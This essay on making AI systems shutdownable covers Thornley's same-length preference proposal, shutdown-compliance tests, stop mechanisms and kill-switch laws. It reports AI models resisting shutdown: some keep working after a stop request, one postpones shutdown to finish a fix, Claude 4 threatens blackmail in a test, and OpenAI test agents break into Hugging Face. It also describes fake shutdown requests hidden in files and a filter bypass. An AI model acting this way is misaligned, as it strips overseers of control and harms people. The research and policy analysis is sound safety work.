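An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Resisting raises the average only by making a long run more likely, and an agent with Thornley's preferences places no value on that. It compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short run, and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is wrong.

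The argument rests on the assumption that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. In Thornley's illustration, an ice-cream shop picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer who has no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. The same assumption explains why the agent does not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Both options leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one, so the agent is choosing between different odds of the two lengths rather than between the lengths themselves.

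### Objections to same-length preferences

Thorstad argues that the proposal makes agents much less useful, because a longer run is often better for the people the agent serves. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while an agent that chooses between the short and long runs at random averages 3. If the second coin were worth 400, the random agent would average 201 and lose almost half of the available value. With more possible run lengths, it could lose an even larger share.

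Thornley answers that agents in the real world will rarely be certain how long any option will let them run, so they won't choose at random in this way. He shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent can also invest for the future. It adds up each option's value over the possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose one option earns the user $1 immediately and another earns $3 in the second period, if the agent is still running. The first earns $1 whether the run is short or long, for a total of 2. The second earns nothing in a short run and $3 in a long one, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

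This is sensible if the chance of early shutdown is 1%, but the agent would make the same choice if it were 99%, even though investing would then earn three cents on average and the alternative would earn a dollar. Developers could give the possible run lengths different weights in training, but the agent would not adjust those weights as the risk of shutdown changed. Thorstad is therefore right that the proposal has a drawback. How much it matters depends on how often an agent's work requires it to judge or influence how long it will run.

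Other objections concern cases where the agent might still escape shutdown. Thornley considers three:

- The agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. He recommends having several ways to shut it down, since it is unlikely to block them all by chance.
- The agent might create other agents that resist. He replies that copying itself is the easiest way to create them, and the copies would share its preferences. Training a different kind of agent would take more work and be easier for people to notice.
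- The agent might treat successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. Comparing runs of the same length then no longer settles the matter. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because success with little effort would be even better evidence of its power.

The reply about new agents is the weakest of these, because an agent can also hand part of its work to an existing model from another company, and that model may have ordinary preferences. The proposal also covers only part of corrigibility. It aims to stop an agent from interfering with a switch that other people control. But an agent asked to shut itself down would usually have to give up some work to change the length of its run, and it has learned not to do that.

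### Training small agents this way

To produce these preferences, developers have an agent attempt the same task many times and pay it less for repeating the same length of run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents that moved around a small grid and collected coins. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

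where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how many earlier attempts had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run twice. On its third attempt, a long run multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a short one by about 1.11. The agent would do well to alternate, but the researchers prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

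Cullen and colleagues tested whether agents trained like this behave the same way in unfamiliar settings. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. They scored usefulness as the share of coin value the agent collected out of what was available in a run of its chosen length. On 200 new grids, agents trained with two different algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, compared with 0 for ordinary agents. They were also more useful, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from learning their training grids too closely. However, this measure of usefulness does not count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run, which is the loss that worries Thorstad.

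They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In 1,000 new cases, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, while a version trained in the ordinary way chose the long run every time.

In another test, closer to the real concern, the models could earn more by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The ordinary model did this in 91% of 100 cases and the specially trained one in 47%. That is a large drop, but choosing at random would give roughly the same 47%, and no company would accept an agent that undermined its supervisor half the time. Thornley predicts that an agent will reliably allow shutdown when the length of its run is uncertain and resisting has a downside. Cullen and colleagues plan to test that prediction but have not yet done so.

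No one has shown that these preferences would survive the training of a much more capable system. Cullen and colleagues accept that making an agent reliably neutral might be as hard as giving it the right goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a developer can measure the length of a run directly, while judging whether an agent has good values is much harder.

### Training models to accept oversight

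Companies that sell AI models use a less formal method, writing down how a model should behave and then training it to behave that way. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist oversight through lies, sabotage or escape. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI said the model should not have goals of its own, including self-preservation and avoiding shutdown.

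Anthropic says that training is imperfect and could give Claude harmful values without Claude noticing. It therefore wants Claude to accept oversight even if Claude is not persuaded by the argument for it. This is meant to avoid the main weakness of the off-switch game, in which a robot stops deferring once it trusts its own judgement more than the person's. But developers can learn what training on a document has achieved only by testing the model, whereas the formal proposals give reasons to expect certain behaviour.

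The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues give some encouraging results. When the models could check a request's signature, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with at least 99.7% of requests in each of the three collections of programming work. But xAI's Grok 4.6 did almost as well, so the results do not show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents were responsible.

The models complied much less reliably without the signature check. On one collection, Fable 5's rate of non-compliance rose from 0% to 23%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.3% to 3.7%. A model has some reason to doubt an unsigned request, but in 77% of the failures without the check, across all seven models, the model kept working without formally refusing or postponing the shutdown. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of these cases.

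Confirming the signature did not always help either. In the records of real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had verified that the request was genuine. In a test on another collection, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

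The low rates also come from a narrow range of situations. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with all 3,000 requests in the developers' tests, but those requests came from only 50 sessions. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of similar sessions could contain a situation in which the model would not comply. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions rather than harmful goals picked up in training.

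Biyani and colleagues also point out that their test begins when the request arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. An earlier Anthropic experiment, described by Thorstad, shows why this matters. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This was an older model in an invented situation, so it does not show how current models behave. But a test that only sent the model a request to stop would not have revealed the threat.

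### Whom does a corrigible system serve?

Corrigibility can protect people from a system's mistakes, but a system that always accepts correction will accept it from bad people as well as good ones. If a thief steals the model, or a government takes over the company that runs it, the new controllers could retrain it for surveillance or repression, and a perfectly corrigible system would help them.

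One reply is that accepting shutdown is different from following orders. A system can let anyone in charge switch it off and still refuse to help them do harm. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution, under which Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, it should stop helping but still not resist shutdown, which would only deprive the thief of its use.

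This reply works well for shutdown but less well for correction in general. People who can retrain the system can train away its refusals, and a system that accepts retraining will not stop them. Protection then has to come from outside the system, such as from security around the model's files or a rule that no single employee can change its training.

Signatures can help a system tell its real operator from an impostor. In tests without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and data that each model read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26, GPT-5.6 Sol for 12 and Fable 5 for one. Anyone who could place text in the right file could have halted some of these agents. But a signature proves only who sent a request, so it doesn't protect against an authorised operator with bad intentions.

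The alternative to corrigibility is to let the system decide which corrections are legitimate. Suppose one correction in 1,000 is an abuse of power, and the system recognises 90% of abuses but wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate corrections. In 1,000 corrections it would reject about one abuse and ten legitimate ones. Some of those ten might be attempts to repair the fault that distorted its judgement. Defenders of such a system can answer that preventing one coup could be worth delaying many repairs, and the calculation doesn't settle that. But people would be relying on the system's judgement before they had any good way to check it. Until they have one, the case for corrigibility is strong, provided that the people who hold the controls are accountable to others.

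## What does it take to stop a running system, and who may order it?

Even an agent that does not resist can be hard to stop. The bus company can end the agent's program on its own computers, but the agent may have left other programs running, and stopping it will not recover money it has already spent. If the fault is in the underlying model, only the provider can stop the copies it runs for other customers, and the provider may not know that anything is wrong. Lawmakers have begun to consider who should be able to order a provider to act.

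### What "off" can mean

The smallest measure is to halt one agent by ending the program that connects the model to its tools. The agent then takes no new steps, but any task it has already handed to another system continues. If it told the depot's computer to reorder solvent every Friday, the orders will still go out.

Revoking the agent's credentials has a wider effect. An agent proves its identity to a bank or a supplier with a password, a key or a temporary pass called a token. Once the bank stops accepting these, the agent can't pay anyone, even if a copy of its program is running on a machine that nobody has checked. Revocation may take time, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. It can also interrupt other people's work. If the agent logs in with the purchasing manager's password, revoking that password locks her out too.

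Cutting the agent's network connection blocks its access to other systems, even if it has credentials nobody knew about. If the company rents its model over the internet, the cut also separates the agent's program from the model that chooses its next step. But an agent whose model runs on the same machine can keep working with whatever it finds there, and engineers can no longer monitor it remotely.

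If the fault affects every customer, the provider has to stop every copy of the model it runs. This also stops copies that were working properly, including some that other companies rely on.

Even that does not affect copies that other people hold. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help. A government can order a company to delete them, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines, explains why such orders are hard to verify. Weights are quick to copy, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum in 2021 to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent, it relied on the company's sworn statement that it had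 deleted them.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Suppose the bus company's agent pays invoices, and a fault makes it send a duplicate payment of $2,000 every minute. An accountant notices after 20 minutes and halts the agent, which prevents further duplicates but doesn't recover the $40,000 already sent. The bank has not yet processed 12 of the payments, so the company cancels those and saves $24,000. Five suppliers return one payment each, for a total of $10,000. The other three payments went to a supplier that has since gone bankrupt, and the company loses $6,000.

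Rollback means restoring a system to an earlier saved state. It works well for things the company controls completely, such as the settings on its test rig, but it can cause trouble when the outside world has changed since the save. If the company restores its accounts to the copy saved just before the fault, they will no longer show the duplicate payments, although the bank has sent the money. They will also lack every correct entry that staff made during those 20 minutes. Accountants therefore usually leave the wrong payment on record and add a new entry for the refund. Restoring an old copy may also destroy the evidence of what went wrong, so engineers who do it should save the logs first.

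A halt can also interrupt the agent halfway through a payment. If the bank has received the instruction but the agent has not yet recorded sending it, the agent may send it again after a restart. Programmers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference number before the halt, so that the bank rejects any number it has already received.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the payment example, the loss depends mostly on how long the accountant takes to notice. Detection was also the main difficulty in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face:

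- **May:** The behaviour that led to the break-in appeared in OpenAI's research environment, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's security team, with the help of its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.
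- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced publicly that its models were responsible.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

About 1,200 agents took part in the test, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's first account described a much smaller incident. The company also disputed early reporting on its slow response. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* reports that OpenAI told Reuters the news agency's story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. The dates above for Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's later technical report.

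Hugging Face could defend its own computers but could not stop the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but did not connect them to the attack until a week after the attack ended. If the agents had turned to a company with weaker defences on 14 July, Hugging Face's success would not have protected that company. A reliable way to trace the activity to OpenAI could have shortened the delay, because Hugging Face would have known whom to call.

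### Preparing to stop an agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of this kind. It recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed environment that limits what it can affect. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow.

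The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. It wants them to log what agents do and make each action traceable to a particular system or user. A bus company that gave its agent a separate account would meet part of this recommendation and could revoke the agent's access without locking out the purchasing manager.

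Under earlier NCSC guidance, as CyberMaterial summarises it, an organisation should decide who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and may shut it down before putting it to work. It should also use temporary credentials that it can revoke when a task ends. This advice is sensible but voluntary. An organisation also needs to practise the shutdown, so that it finds out before an emergency if the person with the authority lacks the password.

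A company also has to make sure that a warning leads to action. OpenAI's technical report includes a plan to prevent another incident through containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. A company can link monitoring to a stop by having the system pause automatically if nobody clears a severe alert by a deadline. Suppose a monitor at the bus company detects the first duplicate payment at 11 p.m., when nobody is at work. With a 30-minute deadline for an engineer to clear the alert, the agent will send about 30 duplicates, worth $60,000, before it is paused, compared with 480, worth $960,000, if it keeps running until someone reads the alert at 7 a.m.

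An immediate automatic shutdown would limit the loss to a payment or two, but every false alarm would halt the company's payments. The deadline gives an engineer time to dismiss false alarms, although someone who sees enough of them may start clearing alerts without reading them. The company could use an immediate shutdown for large payments and a deadline for small ones.

### When other people depend on the system

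Stopping a system can do damage, for example if an agent halts while battery cells are charging. Perez compares AI systems to chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent. The operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order.

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that an order to cut off some users can cut off all of them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of approved organisations had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models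 from everyone. It restored access in stages, and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a new filter to block a known way around the safeguards.

The order affected more users than it targeted because Anthropic could not stop the service for only some users. Anthropic also disputed the need for the order, arguing that the bypass was limited and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the stop did more good than harm.

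Officials can justify acting on weaker evidence when they have more precise controls than a full shutdown. Suppose a full shutdown would cost a model's users $50 million and prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion. On cost alone, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of the accident is above 5%. If disabling one dangerous capability would prevent the same accident for $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%. This holds only if the smaller measure works equally well, which may be hard to know in an emergency.

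### What has stopped harmful systems so far

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to find out how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, with 1,480 cases from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately classified the other 1,400, recording what had stopped each system and what could have. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

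Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80%) involved no stop. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, just over half of the 1,213, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the means to carry it out. The reason was usually legal. In 506 cases nobody had the authority to stop the system, and in 126 the technology was lacking.

One of Perez's examples of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and journalists documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but by Perez's account it stayed in use because no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. The example is open to question because Wisconsin's Supreme Court had the chance to stop judges there from using the program. It considered a challenge and allowed them to continue, with some cautions.

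Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops that did happen, and cut-offs built into the system for only 32. Companies withdrew 76 systems, government agencies halted 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it produced racist messages. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes.

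The pattern is different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision. The table combines his stop rates with his counts of what was missing, and the remainder are unused stops.

| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic (883 incidents) | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
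| Assists a human decision (210) | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic (120) | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system lacked a usable stop, the missing element was technical, so new legal powers alone would not have helped. But across the 82 agentic incidents in which nobody stopped the system, the most common situation was that somebody had a way to stop it and did not use it. Perez describes a similar failure on an escalator near Boston, where a man fell and became trapped in February 2026. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

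These figures give only a rough picture of software agents because Perez's agentic category also includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. A system resisted being stopped in two of the 1,213 incidents. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two AI models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He had no measure of agreement for the division between legal and technical gaps. That division also depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal problems. Anyone who thinks platforms lack a reliable way to detect such content would classify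 many of those cases as technical.

The 80% figure does not mean that people fail to stop four in five dangerous systems, because the database will contain too few successes. A company that halts an agent before it harms anyone may never report it. Perez also does not count a withdrawal as a success if the harm is already complete. This rule is reasonable, but it groups a car crash that lasts a second with a program that courts used for years.

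### Who may press the button in Europe and Asia?

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in certain products and in sensitive decisions about people. Human overseers must be able to interrupt these systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organisation that uses the system assigns the people who can press it. That organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think it presents certain risks. Public authorities may not press the button themselves, but national authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall some systems, and the European Commission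 can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duty to provide a stop button is not yet in effect. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into already regulated products. The change became law in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even after those dates, Article 14 will leave much undefined, including what counts as a safe state for an agent halfway through a set of payments.

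Vietnam and South Korea give public officials a more direct role. Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers must take technical measures to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can order a suspension when necessary. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to carry it out.

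### California's proposals

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut those models down fully and promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

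Newsom returned to the idea after the Hugging Face incident. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order giving state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory "kill switch" was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not require a kill switch. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures he asked officials to consider came from the bill he had vetoed.

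Newsom published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and the state could order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says this power would apply if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Faster reporting would help officials only once a company has noticed an incident, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to recognise the agents as its own.

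The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills based on them when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

### The bills in Congress

No federal law in the United States sets out who may halt a running AI system. In June, the government used export controls against Anthropic's models because those controls were available, though Congress had not designed them for that purpose. In an executive order the same month, the government recognised the risks of AI agents but did not settle who can order a halt.

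Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block users, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down completely. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the bill in detail.

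Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict access to an AI system or shut it down after certain incidents. These include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, as well as unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might restrict access before requiring a full shutdown. The company, rather than officials, would carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, and notify users where possible. It might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier model. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

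In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy sponsored a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. He tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* that Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it on 16 September. One objection shows little about how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote. Perez reported in early October that Congress had not yet enacted such a law. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and does not mention stopping a system.

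### Should governments require a switch?

Supporters of a mandated switch point out that American developers have no legal duty to keep one. Lieu argues in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) that this becomes more dangerous as AI systems move from answering questions to making payments and controlling transport. A developer also has a commercial reason to delay a shutdown, because it loses revenue as soon as the system stops, while other people may bear most of the harm if the system keeps running. A law could settle in advance who decides and on what evidence. Even Anthropic, which opposed the June order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

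Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack. The Hugging Face incident supports his view, because the attack ended on 13 July, a week before officials would have known which company to call. Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power, and companies to aim only for the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

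The bill covers systems that outside users can reach and that earn large revenues, so it might not have applied to one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had not yet released to customers. It would also apparently exclude a developer that only publishes its weights for others to run, even though those copies are the hardest to recall.

Most of these objections concern the government's power to give orders. They are weaker against a duty on companies to build, maintain and practise using a way to stop their systems. A company could then act as soon as it discovered a problem, without waiting for an official. The duty would not make anyone notice the problem sooner, and Thierer is right that some companies would do only the minimum. But even a poor shutdown mechanism is usually better than none, provided that the company protects it from attackers who want to disrupt the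 service.

The case for letting a government order a shutdown is strongest when a company refuses to act, and California's recommendations would limit the power to that situation. Officials would still need access to the company's evidence, and the company would need a way to challenge a mistaken order. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone can do so, as well as emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents depend on, such as cloud computing. He would also require backup arrangements for when a stop fails. None of the 40 laws and policies he examined fully settles when a stopped system may run again. Without a rule on restarting, officials could keep a system off long after its developer had repaired it, or the developer could restart it before anyone else had checked the repair.
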